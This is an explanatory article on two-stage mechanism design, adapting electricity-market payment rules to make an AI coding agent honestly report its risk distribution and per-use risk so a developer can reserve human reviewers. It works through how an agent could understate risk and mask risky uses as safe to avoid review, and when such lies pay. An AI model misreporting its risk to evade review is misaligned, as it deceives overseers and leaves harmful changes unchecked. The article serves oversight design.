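# Eliciting truthful risk distributions from AI systems with two-stage mechanisms

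## Reporting a risk distribution first and each case later

A two-stage mechanism is a set of rules for collecting information at two different times from someone who may have reasons to misstate it. At the first stage, the reporter states a probability distribution describing how often each kind of case will come up. At the second stage, the reporter says what each case is as it arrives. The party running the mechanism has to plan based on the first report and can correct the plan, at a cost, after hearing the second. Computer scientists posed the problem in 2007, and engineers then took it up for electricity markets.

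The same sequence applies to deploying an AI system. Before deployment, the developer asks the system how often its uses will turn out risky, and uses the answer to decide how much human review to pay for. That answer is the system's risk distribution, the probabilities of the different case types. A case type is the category a single use falls into, such as risky or safe, and the system reports it for each use after deployment. The developer wants both reports to be true but usually can't check either directly.

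### Private information and truthful reports

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to reveal what only they know. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the subject to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Economists call a participant's private information, which the others don't have, the participant's type. The theory assumes that participants tell the truth only if it is in their interest.

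A rule is incentive compatible when truthful reporting is the reporter's best strategy. The strength of this guarantee depends on what "best" assumes about the other participants. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, each participant's strategy is best given what the others are actually doing, so someone who suspects the others of lying may no longer have a reason to be honest. Designers prefer dominance when possible, because participants then don't have to guess what the others will do.

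In the classic example, residents report what a bridge would be worth to them, and the town builds it if the total exceeds the cost. Suppose the cost is 100 and everyone else's reports add up to 80. The last resident then pays 20 if the town builds, whatever number that resident reported. A false report can change the outcome only by blocking a bridge worth more than 20 to that resident or by getting one built that is worth less, so reporting the true value is a dominant strategy. The charge of 20 is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which equals the cost that a participant's presence imposes on everyone else. The mechanism assumes that people trade money against everything else at a constant rate, and the payments generally don't add up to the cost of the bridge.

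Unlike a resident who knows what the bridge is worth, a forecaster knows only a probability, which a single outcome rarely proves wrong. The standard tool for forecasts is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability against what then happened. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats the score as a penalty to minimize, while *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats it as a reward to maximize. The two conventions differ only in sign.

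The oldest such rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4:

- stating 0.4 gives an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24;
- stating 0.2 gives 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.28.

Shading the forecast adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty, so honesty is strictly better for a forecaster who cares only about the score. If the false forecast also benefits the forecaster elsewhere by more than 0.04, the Brier score alone won't prevent it. One can multiply the penalty, but somebody has to choose the multiplier. Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, note that a strictly proper rule governs which belief a person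 communicates, while the quality of the belief depends on the person's own ability to gather information. A reporter with a mistaken view of its own risk will therefore honestly report that view, whatever the multiplier.

### Deciding before the facts are in

Scoring rules don't describe how anyone uses the forecast. The theory's model of that comes from stochastic optimization. In *Approximation Algorithms for 2-Stage Stochastic Optimization Problems*, Swamy and Shmoys (2006) trace the field to work by George Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale in the 1950s. Its most common model has two stages. The decision maker first commits to an action x, at cost c(x), knowing only the probabilities. The decision maker then learns the facts, called a scenario A, and may add a recourse action y, a correction that costs f(x, y) in that scenario. The aim is to choose x to minimize c(x) plus the expected cost of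 the corrections.

Swamy and Shmoys give the example of a company deciding where to open facilities before it knows its customers' demand. It can open some now and more after the orders come in, but a facility opened in a hurry usually costs more. The best plan is normally to open some early and add others if needed, and how many to open early depends on the probabilities of different levels of demand.

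A developer needs time to hire and schedule competent reviewers and familiarize them with the work, and an AI system may finish a task long before anyone could find a reviewer at short notice. Waiting for the cases means paying the late price for every risky use, but reserving review for every use wastes money if nearly all of them are safe. The first-stage decision is what the developer fixes in advance, here the amount of review to reserve. A false risk distribution distorts this decision before any use has taken place.

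### From a network of cables to the power grid

Work on two-stage optimization generally assumes that the decision maker knows the distribution, or can at least draw samples from it. In 2007 Ieong, So and Sundararajan, in *Stochastic Mechanism Design*, dropped that assumption. In their leading example, customers sit at the nodes of a tree-shaped network and want a service that comes from the root. The planner can build the connecting links now or later, and later costs more. At first each customer knows only a probability distribution over what the service will be worth. They called this distribution the customer's supertype, and the value that later materializes the type. (They wrote δ for the supertype and θ for the type. Later papers swapped the letters, and the later usage, θ for the distribution and δ for the case, is the one to remember.)

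In their mechanism, customers first report their distributions, and the planner decides what to build and sets a first round of payments. Once the values materialize, customers report them, and the planner takes recourse actions and sets a second round of payments. In the companion overview *Mechanism Design for Stochastic Optimization Problems*, Ieong, Sundararajan and So point out that a participant can now tell an elaborate lie that spans both stages. They found payments that make honesty an equilibrium at each stage, given what people know at that stage and provided that the others are honest too. They also proved that, if payments only flow from customers to the planner and participation is voluntary, no mechanism that always picks the best plan can make honesty a dominant strategy. The obstacle is that one customer's inconsistent reports, such as a low distribution followed by a high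 value, can make honesty a losing policy for everyone else.

That obstacle needs at least two participants, but another of their results applies even with one. If the planner's choices depend on both reports, a participant who can foresee how its own case will turn out may gain by lying about the distribution. This matters little for a household, since hardly anyone foresees next month's consumption day by day. It may matter more for an AI system that can influence what its own cases will be.

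This work had a practical motive in electricity markets. A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, slow generators need their schedules a day ahead, and reserves that can fill a gap at short notice are expensive. *A Two Stage Stochastic Mechanism for Selling Random Power* (Dahlin and Jain, 2018) presents a day-ahead auction for renewable power in which buyers state both what energy is worth to them and what a shortfall would cost them. *An Efficient and Incentive-Compatible Mechanism for Energy Storage Markets* (Satchidanandan and Dahleh, 2020) considers electric cars used as batteries, and gives a small example in which either the first or the later report can be wrong.

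An operator must deliver one unit of energy in the second half of the day. A slow generator can produce it then at a cost of 2, or produce it in the first half at no cost and store it in a parked car. If the owner has to leave early, the stored energy goes with the car and the operator buys a replacement from the reserve, for a total cost of 10. If the probability of an early departure is p, storage costs 10p on average, so the operator should use the car only when p is below 0.2. Suppose p is 0.21. An owner who reports this truthfully gets nothing, because the operator won't use the car. By reporting 0.19 instead, the owner gets the car charged and has a 21% chance of keeping the energy for free, while the expected cost to the system rises from 2 to 2.1.

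An owner can gain more by lying in the second report than in the first. An owner who truthfully reported a p of 0.19 can then claim an unnecessary early departure and keep the whole unit, whereas honesty would have brought 0.19 of a unit on average. The system's cost rises from 1.9 to 10. The operator can't tell from a single early departure whether it was needed.

*Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* (Satchidanandan and Dahleh, 2022) extends the setting to play that repeats every day. Each participant reports its distribution once, on the first day, and its type on each day after that. Repetition gives participants more ways to lie, since each day's report can depend on everything that has happened so far. It also gives the operator a record to compare with the original claim. Satchidanandan points out in seminar slides of the same title that the VCG payment alone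 makes truth-telling only a Nash equilibrium. The 2022 paper adds penalties based on the record, which make truth-telling each participant's best strategy as long as the others avoid strategies that would bankrupt themselves.

A companion paper, *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2022), applies the rule to customers who agree to cut consumption when power is short. The customers state probabilities for their next-day consumption and costs, and give actual figures only if the operator calls on them. In a simulation with 10,000 customers, the usual alternative, a flat rebate per unit saved, cost society almost three times as much. The simulated customers were assumed to report truthfully under the new mechanism, so the result shows the value of honest reports but not whether real customers would give them.

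There is some evidence that real participants don't report truthfully under current rules. Koumpis and colleagues compared day-ahead reports with actual consumption in three European countries and found the reports persistently too low, especially overnight and in the evening. Ordinary forecasting error would produce both overestimates and underestimates. They attribute the gap to prosumers, participants who both consume and generate electricity. By understating demand, a prosumer enlarges the next day's shortfall and then sells electricity to cover it. They infer this from the pattern of errors, since nobody can observe what a participant expected to use. The explanation is consistent with their model, in which an ordinary consumer's gain from understating shrinks as the market grows but a prosumer's does not. They propose an extra charge of adjustable strength, built from a strictly proper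 scoring rule. A stronger charge deters more lying but also costs honest participants more when their true demand is unusual.

### The same moves with an AI system

The parts of the electricity setting have fairly natural counterparts.

| Part | Electricity market | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Grid operator | Developer |
| Who reports | Household, firm or car owner | AI system |
| Stated once (θ) | Probabilities of consumption and costs | Risk distribution over uses |
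| Stated each time (δ) | That day's actual figures | Case type of one use |
| First-stage decision | Schedule of the slow generator | Review reserved in advance |
| Recourse action | Energy from the fast reserve | A reviewer called late |
| Payment | Money | Reward or permissions |

The last row is the least secure. In the economic models, a participant's utility is the value it gets from the outcome plus or minus a sum of money, and everyone wants money. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, replace money with a reward schedule. The schedule can be graded, as in post-training, where developers reinforce desired behavior in a model that has already learned from text, or all-or-nothing, as when a user allows or forbids certain actions on a computer. Raising a reward need not cost the developer any money, which removes the budget problem in the bridge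 example. But it creates a worse problem, because the developer doesn't know what the system wants, or whether "wants" is the right word. Bergemann and colleagues offer a literal reading, in which a model's preferences are its rewards, and a looser one, in which "preferences" is shorthand for behavior coherent enough to describe as if the model maximized something.

Rewards in training also differ from wages because training can change the agent being rewarded. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a training strategy as a choice of environment, data, objective and algorithm that produces an agent. A bill doesn't change the household that receives it, but training a model on its reports may change its dispositions. A proof that holds preferences fixed and varies the payments therefore doesn't automatically apply to training.

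Language models seem to respond to payoffs in some settings. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which language models setting prices for competing sellers charged more than the competitive level without being told to collude. This is a reason to take incentives seriously, but it is little evidence about whether payments can make a model's reports honest.

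Satchidanandan and Dahleh wrote their payment rule for firms and households. Such a participant knows roughly how it behaves and bears the consequences of its own cases, and their theoretical model assumes that nature draws its type. A developer can't assume any of this about a trained AI model, and would have to test whether a language model has any accurate information about its own risk distribution. The question here is which parts of the rule, if any, still work for AI systems.

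### A coding agent and its reviewers

For example, a developer deploys a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision, and gives it a credit of 5 for each use. The true risk distribution is 40% risky uses and 60% safe ones. A use might be risky because the change touches code that handles passwords or payments. The agent reports a distribution once, before deployment, and nothing forces it to report the true one.

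The developer can reserve a reviewer in advance, which costs the developer 1 per use and the agent 0.3 in delay. Without a reservation, the developer can still call a reviewer after the agent reports a use as risky, at a cost of 4. A risky use that nobody reviews does harm of 10. All amounts are in the same unit. For the agent, one can think of this unit as points of credit.

The 0.3 is small, but it gives the agent a possible motive to understate the risk. If a low enough reported risk would lead the developer to skip the reservation, the agent can avoid the delay by reporting a risk that low. With no reviewer reserved, the agent can then report a risky use as safe at the second stage, in which case there is no review and the harm follows. Whether the agent gains from this depends on who bears the loss of 10. In Satchidanandan and Dahleh's model, the reporter's payoff depends on what the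 case really was, whatever it reported, so the matching assumption is that the agent bears the loss itself.

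## The payment rule that makes truth the best policy

Under Satchidanandan and Dahleh's rule, the reporter pays a charge that depends on its reported distribution, a correction after each use, and a fine whenever its reported case types don't fit that distribution. If the coding agent itself bears the loss of 10 from an unreviewed risky use, it gets 3.7 per use by telling the truth and less by telling any lie that changes the developer's decision.

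### The order of moves

The developer begins by announcing how it will turn reports into decisions and payments, and it keeps to these rules afterwards. The moves then follow in this order:

1. The reporter, which alone knows its true risk distribution θ, reports a distribution θ̂, which may be false.
2. The developer makes the first-stage decision.
3. A use begins. Nature draws its case type δ from θ, and the reporter observes δ and reports a case type δ̂, which may also be false.
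4. The developer chooses a recourse action, and the reporter makes its payment for that use.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once, while steps 3 and 4 repeat indefinitely, once per use. The model allows any number of simultaneous reporters, and they may randomize. A reporter could stay honest for a thousand uses and then start lying, or lie only after the developer has called several reviewers in a row.

The developer does whatever would maximize expected welfare if all the reports were true. Welfare is the value of the outcome to the reporters minus the developer's costs. W*(θ) is the highest expected welfare per use that the developer can reach when the true distribution is θ.

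If a reserved reviewer checks every use of the coding agent, reserving costs 1.3 per use, which is 1 for the developer plus 0.3 for the agent's delay. Without a reservation, the developer calls a reviewer for each use that the agent reports as risky, since a late call costs 4 and the harm would be 10. If the agent reports a probability q of a risky use, the developer expects late calls to cost 4q per use. The two plans cost the same at q = 0.325, so the developer reserves a reviewer when the reported risk is above 32.5%. At the true risk of 40%, late calls would cost 1.6 per use, so reserving is better and welfare is 5 − 1.3 = 3.7.

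### What the reporter pays

The first-stage payment is a VCG charge, which the developer calculates from the reported distributions:

charge = W*(others) − (expected value to others − developer's expected cost)

Here W*(others) is the welfare the developer could reach if this reporter were absent, and the part in parentheses is what everyone else gets when the reporter is present. With a single reporter there are no others, so W*(others) is zero and the charge is the developer's expected cost. The coding agent pays 1 per use if it reports 40%. If it reports 10%, it pays 0.4, because the developer then expects one late call in every ten uses.

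On its own, this charge would reward a lie. The agent could claim 10%, avoid the delay, and then honestly report every risky use. Reviewers would catch all of them, so the agent would suffer no harm and keep 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 instead of 3.7. The developer would have to make four late calls in every ten uses, at a cost of 1.6 per use, and collect only 0.4.

The fine removes this opportunity. After every use, the developer runs a frequency test, which compares each case type's share of the reports so far with the probability the reporter gave at the start. If the gap is too wide for any case type, the reporter pays a fine. The permitted gap shrinks toward zero as the record grows, slightly more slowly than chance fluctuations do. A reporter that claimed 10% and then reported honestly would have a record approaching 40% risky, so from some point on it would fail the test at every use.

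The fines have to grow faster than the number of uses. Suppose the fine for failing at use number l is l². A failure at use 1,000 then costs a million, or 1,000 per use so far, and a failure at use 10,000 costs 10,000 per use so far. If a reporter keeps failing, its average fine per use therefore has no upper limit. A reporter that fails only a finite number of times pays a fixed total, so its average fine per use shrinks to zero as the number of uses grows.

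Satchidanandan and Dahleh add a test for coordination. Participants can all observe the planner's past decisions and could use them as a shared signal for when to lie, so the planner also checks that each participant's reports are statistically independent of everyone else's and imposes the same fine if they aren't. This test doesn't apply when there is only one reporter.

The remaining payment is the correction after each use. It equals the outcome's value to the reporter, assuming its latest report is true, minus the value the developer expected from the reported distribution. When the result is negative, the developer pays the reporter. Satchidanandan and Dahleh call this retroactive compensation in their slides.

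In the electric-car example, suppose the stored energy is worth 1 to an owner who truthfully reported a 0.19 probability of leaving early with it, so the expected value is 0.19. Under the correction, an owner who reports an early departure pays 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, and an owner who reports none receives 0.19. An owner who stays and says so ends the day with 0.19. An owner who stays but falsely claims to leave early keeps energy worth 1 and pays 0.81, so also ends with 0.19. The false claim no longer brings any gain that day, and the frequency test catches an owner who makes it habitually.

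In the coding example, the correction is always zero. If the agent's reports are true, every use, risky or safe, is worth 4.7 to it under a reservation and 5 without one.

### Participants who avoid ruin

A developer with a single reporter could omit the frequency test. Ieong and colleagues found payments that charge participants for the planner's actual costs instead of its expected costs. With these payments, an agent that claims 10% and then honestly reports every risky use pays 1.6 per use and keeps 3.4, less than the 3.7 it gets from telling the truth throughout.

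With several participants, inconsistent reports are a problem for these simpler payments. If one participant's reported case types don't fit the distribution it reported, another may gain by reporting a false distribution that offsets the error. Satchidanandan and Dahleh's fines would ruin any participant whose reports were inconsistent in this way, so a participant doesn't have to assume that the others are honest, only that they will avoid ruin.

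The formal version of this idea is the dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium. A strategy is non-bankrupting if the participant's long-run average payoff stays above minus infinity with probability one, whatever the others do and whatever the true distributions are. Satchidanandan and colleagues explain that when the participants' own costs are bounded, this condition rules out only strategies that could lead a participant to pay an infinite amount on average.

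A set of strategies, one for each participant, is a dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium if each strategy is non-bankrupting and, with probability one, does at least as well as any alternative against every combination of non-bankrupting strategies the others might use. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium and slightly weaker than dominance, which would also require each strategy to do at least as well as any alternative when others use bankrupting strategies. With a single reporter, the definition just means that the reporter has no better strategy.

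Satchidanandan and Dahleh's theorem has three parts:

- Truthful reporting by everyone is a dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium.
- A truthful participant's long-run average payoff is never negative, whatever the others do, provided that no participant's presence lowers the welfare that the planner can reach.
- If everyone is truthful, long-run average welfare equals W*(θ), the highest possible, with probability one.

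The condition in the second part holds for the coding agent, because welfare is at least 3.7 per use with the agent, whatever its risk distribution, and zero without it.

"Truthful" has a slightly weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The reporter must give its true distribution, but it may misreport individual case types as long as the share of uses on which it does so tends to zero. An agent that lied about its first million uses and never again would still count as truthful, because the deployment is endless. This is harmless for a long-run average, but a developer may care a great deal about each of those million uses.

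### Why no lie does better

The proof starts by adding up the payments. After some cancellation, the reporter's long-run average payoff is

W*(θ̂) − W*(others) + average of [v(δ) − v(δ̂)] − average fine

In this formula, v(δ) is the value the reporter gets from the developer's decisions, given the true case type. v(δ̂) is the value it would get from the same decisions if its report were true. For an honest reporter the two are equal, so the bracket is zero.

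An honest reporter also pays no fines on average. Chance alone can push an honest record outside the permitted gap, so a few fines are possible. Satchidanandan and Dahleh set the gap so that, for each case type, the probability of this at use l is at most 1/l^(1+γ), where γ is some positive number. These probabilities add up to a finite total. A standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, then implies that only finitely many such failures occur, with probability one. The average fine therefore tends to zero, and the honest reporter's payoff is W*(θ) − W*(others). (This step strictly covers a reporter that is honest at every use. Someone who lies on a vanishing share of uses could go on failing the test, if that share vanishes more slowly than the permitted gap.)

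A dishonest reporter can either keep failing the test, in which case the fines are unlimited, or pass it from some point on. To pass, it has to report each case type, in the long run, as often as its stated distribution implies. It can therefore lie only by combining a false distribution with a false record that matches it. An agent that claims 10% of uses are risky when the truth is 40% has to report 30 out of every 100 uses as safe when they are risky, which is called masking.

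A consistent lie gains nothing. Suppose the true risk is 40%, but the agent reports 10% and then masks three out of every four risky uses, chosen at random, to match. A developer who knew the truth could produce the same decisions, costs and harm by declining to reserve a reviewer, as if the risk were 10%, and then treating three out of every four risky uses, chosen at random, as safe. This plan was already available when the developer looked for the best response to a 40% risk, so the plan it chose was at least as good.

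After the payments, a consistent reporter ends up with the total welfare that actually results, minus W*(others), which it can't influence. It therefore can't gain by tricking the developer into a plan that yields less welfare. The same argument applies to strategies that change with the history of reports and decisions, because under any strategy that passes the tests, the long-run mix of true and reported case types approaches one that the developer could have simulated.

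This argument holds only if the developer maximizes the same welfare that the payments pass on to the reporter. If the developer has a different aim, the reporter can gain by lying consistently. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (Deng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which buyers report a distribution of bids in advance and commit to bidding according to it, so a buyer can lie consistently by reporting a false distribution and sticking to it. The model assumes the commitment that Satchidanandan and Dahleh enforce with fines. Earlier work that the paper builds on shows that even with this commitment, the classic revenue-maximizing auction fails to elicit true distributions. The seller uses the reported distribution to decide how much to charge, so buyers gain by pretending to be a different kind of buyer.

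The coding agent can also gain by lying if the developer ignores the agent's delay when planning. The developer then compares only its own cost of 1 with 4q, and reserves a reviewer when the reported risk is above 25%. Suppose that the true risk is 27%. If the agent reports it truthfully, the developer reserves a reviewer and the agent is left with 3.7. If the agent instead claims 24.9% and masks the other 2.1%, it pays a charge of 0.996 and suffers harm of 0.21, which leaves about 3.79. The lie is profitable because the developer's plan left out the agent's delay cost of 0.3. A developer that wants truthful reports therefore has to count the reporter's own costs, even if it doesn't otherwise care about them.

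The frequency test compares the case types the agent reports with the distribution the agent reports, and checks neither against the facts. A record in which the agent has masked 30% of its uses passes as easily as an honest one. The facts affect the agent's payoff only through v(δ), the value it gets from how the developer handled the true case. Masking therefore hurts the agent only because the agent itself suffers when a risky use goes unreviewed. If the harm fell on someone else, v(δ) wouldn't include it, and the fines wouldn't compensate for that.

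### The coding agent's best report

When the agent bears the harm and reports truthfully, the developer reserves a reviewer. The agent then receives its credit of 5, loses 0.3 to the delay and pays a charge of 1, which leaves it with 3.7 per use.

If the agent claims 10%, it avoids the delay and pays only 0.4. But it has to mask 30% of its uses to keep its record consistent with the claim, and each masked use reduces its payoff by 10. Its average payoff per use is 5 − 0.4 − 3 = 1.6. If it claims 0%, it pays the developer nothing but has to mask every risky use, so its average payoff is 5 − 4 = 1.0.

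| Reported risk | Developer's plan | Share of uses masked | Charge | Agent's loss from delay or harm | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | Reserve | None | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.70 |
| 32% | Call late | 8% | 1.28 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| 10% | Call late | 30% | 0.40 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| 0% | No reviewers | 40% | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

For any claim q below 32.5%, the agent can get at most 5 − 4q − 10(0.4 − q), which simplifies to 1 + 6q. Each percentage point of understatement saves the agent 0.04 in charges but adds 0.10 in harm. The least damaging lie is a claim just under 32.5%, which leaves the agent with only about 2.95. It would give up 0.75 per use to avoid a delay worth 0.3.

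Claims above 32.5%, by contrast, all lead to the same reservation, and the reserved reviewer checks every use. The agent gets 3.7 whether it says 35%, 40% or 60%, as long as its later reports match. The theorem guarantees only that no lie does better than the truth, so some lies may do equally well. In this example, the developer can count on learning which side of the threshold the risk is on, which is all it needs to decide about reviewers, but not on learning the exact figure. If it wanted that figure for another purpose, such as comparing two agents, it would have to add an incentive for accuracy, for example a small payment from a strictly proper scoring rule.

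### Other ways to use two rounds of information

Economists have found several other ways to work with information that arrives over time. Three are similar enough to this rule that a comparison shows what is distinctive about it.

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) splits the payments into two stages but not the decision. The planner chooses the outcome, participants learn what it is worth to them and report that value, and the planner then sets the final payments. This solves a problem that Satchidanandan and Dahleh's model leaves out, where one person's value for an outcome depends on what other people know. For example, a buyer's value for a used car depends on what the seller knows about its engine. However, Mezzetti's planner has no recourse action, so it can't correct a bad decision after hearing the second report.

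Mezzetti's payments also do less to ensure participation. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, describe a simple two-person trade in which these payments produce honest reports and an efficient outcome but never guarantee that both sides want to take part. The second part of Satchidanandan and Dahleh's theorem guarantees honest participants a nonnegative payoff, but it assumes that each participant's value depends only on its own case type and the planner's decisions.

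In *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000), the planner is a monopolist who wants profit. Buyers know only the distribution of their future values when they sign a contract, and learn their actual values later. In their example, an airline sells to leisure travelers, who value a ticket at $600 for sure, and business travelers, who value it at either $1,000 or nothing with equal probability. The airline offers a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. A business traveler would lose $100 on average with the cheaper ticket, so he prefers the refundable one. A leisure traveler is indifferent, and the model assumes he takes the cheaper ticket. The choice of ticket reveals the traveler's distribution, and the later decision to fly or claim the refund reveals the actual value.

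A developer could offer the coding agent a similar menu, in which the agent pays either 1 per use for a reserved reviewer or nothing in advance and 4 for each late call. With a true risk of 40%, the agent would choose the reservation, which leaves it with 3.7 instead of 3.4. The developer would learn whether the agent's risk is above or below 32.5% without asking for a distribution or running a frequency test. This amounts to charging the agent for actual costs, and it depends just as much on the agent bearing the harm. Otherwise, the agent could choose late calls and never report a risky use. A monopolist airline may use its menu to earn more from business travelers by selling too few tickets to leisure travelers, or by encouraging them to fly when the trip is worth less to them than it costs the airline. Satchidanandan and Dahleh's planner has no reason to create such distortions, because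 it wants the best total outcome.

Quotas can replace payments. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, consider many copies of the same decision and require each person's reports to match a distribution that the planner already knows. In one of their examples, two people vote repeatedly between two options. Each person's preference can be weak or strong and for either option, with all four possibilities equally likely. Everyone would claim a strong preference if there were only one vote, so the planner links many votes and lets each person make each of the four claims exactly a quarter of the time. Someone who exaggerates on one vote then has to understate on another, so people do best by saving their strong claims for the votes that matter most to them.

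The quota works like a frequency test with no permitted gap and no fine, because the planner doesn't accept reports that exceed it. As the number of decisions grows, the results approach what the planner would choose if it knew everyone's preferences. The reports are only approximately truthful, since a person's real preferences rarely fit the quota exactly. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected the original bound on the number of lies this requires. Under the looser bound, the share of lies still shrinks to zero, so the theorem still holds.

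With quotas, a developer doesn't need unlimited fines, but it must already know the distribution it is trying to learn. Quotas could also be dangerous in individual cases, because an agent with a quota of 40 risky reports per 100 uses would have to report a 41st risky use as safe.

*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a softer version of the quota in a repeated setting. The mechanism acts on the participant's reports for part of each block of time. If the frequencies of those reports don't match the distribution, it then replaces the participant's reports with simulated ones that restore the match on average. The proof still requires that the participant can't profit from undetectable lies, meaning those that leave the frequencies as they should be. Satchidanandan and Dahleh's simulation argument shows that consistent lies are also unprofitable in their mechanism. In both cases, the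 frequencies limit which lies are possible, but something else has to make the remaining lies unprofitable.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on five assumptions about the reporter and its uses, each of which a developer would have to check:

- The risk distribution is fixed, and the reporter knows it. Satchidanandan and colleagues allow some change, provided that the number of different distributions grows more slowly than the number of days. A developer who updated an agent every week, and changed its risk each time, would break this condition however long it waited, because the number of distributions would keep pace with the number of days.
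- Nature draws each case type independently of the earlier ones and of other participants' cases, and the reporter can't influence the draw. A month of unusually security-sensitive work would violate this, and so would an agent whose own choices make a use risky. Several copies of the same model may run into the same kinds of trouble at the same time, in which case even honest copies could fail the test for coordination.
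- Each case type affects only the reporter's own value. Other participants and the developer care about what the developer decides, but not directly about whether the use was really risky.
- The reporter maximizes its long-run average payoff. No finite number of uses has any effect on that average, so the theorem gives no reason for honesty to an agent that cares only about its next hundred uses, or that expects the developer to replace it within a year.
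- The developer can impose fines without limit, and the reporter can't escape them. A household can declare bankruptcy. If the most a developer can do to an agent is to stop giving it credit, the fine is at most 5 per use, and an agent that gains enough from a lie in the meantime may accept that.

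## How many uses it takes to expose a false distribution

The frequency test catches a large lie within a few dozen uses, but it can take millions to catch a false claim about a rare risk. The delay doesn't affect Satchidanandan and Dahleh's theorem, which describes an endless deployment, but it matters a great deal to a developer who expects to run an agent for a year.

The numbers below assume the reporter states a false distribution and then reports its cases honestly, because a reporter that masks cases to match its claim always passes.

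### The width of the window

Satchidanandan and Dahleh call the permitted gap between the claim and the record a window. After l uses, the narrowest window they allow is

r(l) = √( ln(2 × l^(1+γ)) / (2l) )

on either side of the claim, where γ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

The window has to shrink to zero, because a permanent gap would make some lies profitable. If the developer always allowed a gap of ten percentage points, the coding agent, whose true risk is 40%, could claim 31% and then honestly report every risky use. Its record would settle nine points above its claim, within the allowed gap, so it would eventually stop paying fines. It would pay a charge of 1.24 and avoid the delay, keeping 3.76 per use instead of the 3.70 it gets for telling the truth.

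If the window shrinks too quickly, however, honest reporters fail. An honest record differs from the true risk by chance, with a standard deviation that falls in proportion to 1/√l. If the window shrank at the same rate, the probability of an honest failure would never decrease. With a window of two standard deviations, an honest reporter would have about a 5% chance of failing at every use, while the fines kept growing. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which a receiver believes a sender's forecasts only while they pass a test, and even a truthful sender may fail if the margin is small enough.

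The logarithm in the formula makes the window shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√l. It comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, under which an honest record is r or more away from the truth after l uses with probability at most 2e^(−2lr²). The proof needs this probability to be no more than 1/l^(1+γ), and solving for r gives the formula. With γ = 0.1, the window has these widths:

| Uses | Window on either side | Standard deviation of an honest record at 40% risk |
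|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.0049 |
| 100,000 | 0.0082 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 0.00049 |

If the coding agent claims 10% and then reports honestly, its record typically leaves the window after about 23 uses. If it claims 32%, this takes about 600 uses.

γ matters more than the theorem implies, because an honest reporter's expected fine can be large even though its average fine tends to zero with probability one. With γ = 0.1, an honest agent with a 40% risk has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being outside the window at use 1,000. If the fine is l², it is a million at that use, so the expected fine is about 30, or six times the agent's credit. A developer can avoid this by choosing a γ above 2, which keeps the total of all expected fines finite. But a γ of 2.5 widens the window at use 1,000 from 6.4 percentage points to about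 11.

### Rare risks

The window has the same width whatever the reported risk. This width suits risks near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, but is much too large for low risks.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's uses destroys data, but the agent claims that none will. The developer therefore decides not to keep a recovery team. After a million uses, the standard deviation of an honest record is about 0.00003, and the window is about 90 times as wide. The record leaves the window after roughly 9.2 million uses, by which time the agent has reported about 9,200 cases of destroyed data. If the deployment ends before then, the agent will probably never pay a fine.

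A sensible developer would reject the claim after the first such report. A likelihood-ratio test formalizes this reasoning. The developer picks an alternative distribution and computes, after each use, how many times more probable the record is under the alternative than under the claim. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe a general version that rejects a claim if this ratio grows without limit. A single risky report is enough to reject a claim of zero risk, because the claim gives that report a probability of zero. If the true probability of a risky report is 1 in 1,000, the first one takes 1,000 uses on average and has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 uses.

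The test also works well against less extreme lies. Suppose the agent claims 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000, and the developer uses 1 in 1,000 as the alternative. Each risky report multiplies the ratio by 10, and each safe report multiplies it by about 0.9991. If the claim is true, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the developer can reject the claim if the ratio reaches 100. Against this lie, that takes about 3,900 uses on average and usually happens at the third or fourth risky report. The frequency test would need about 11.5 million uses.

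The main drawback is that the developer has to choose the alternative. If the true risk is 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the claim, the ratio drifts toward zero and has less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 100. Averaging the ratio over several alternatives helps, but the test then takes longer to detect each one. Satchidanandan and Dahleh's proof requires fines for every kind of persistent mismatch, so a likelihood-ratio test with one alternative can't replace the proof's frequency test. The developer could run both. When the claim is true, the ratio tends to zero, so an honest reporter fails the likelihood-ratio test only finitely often.

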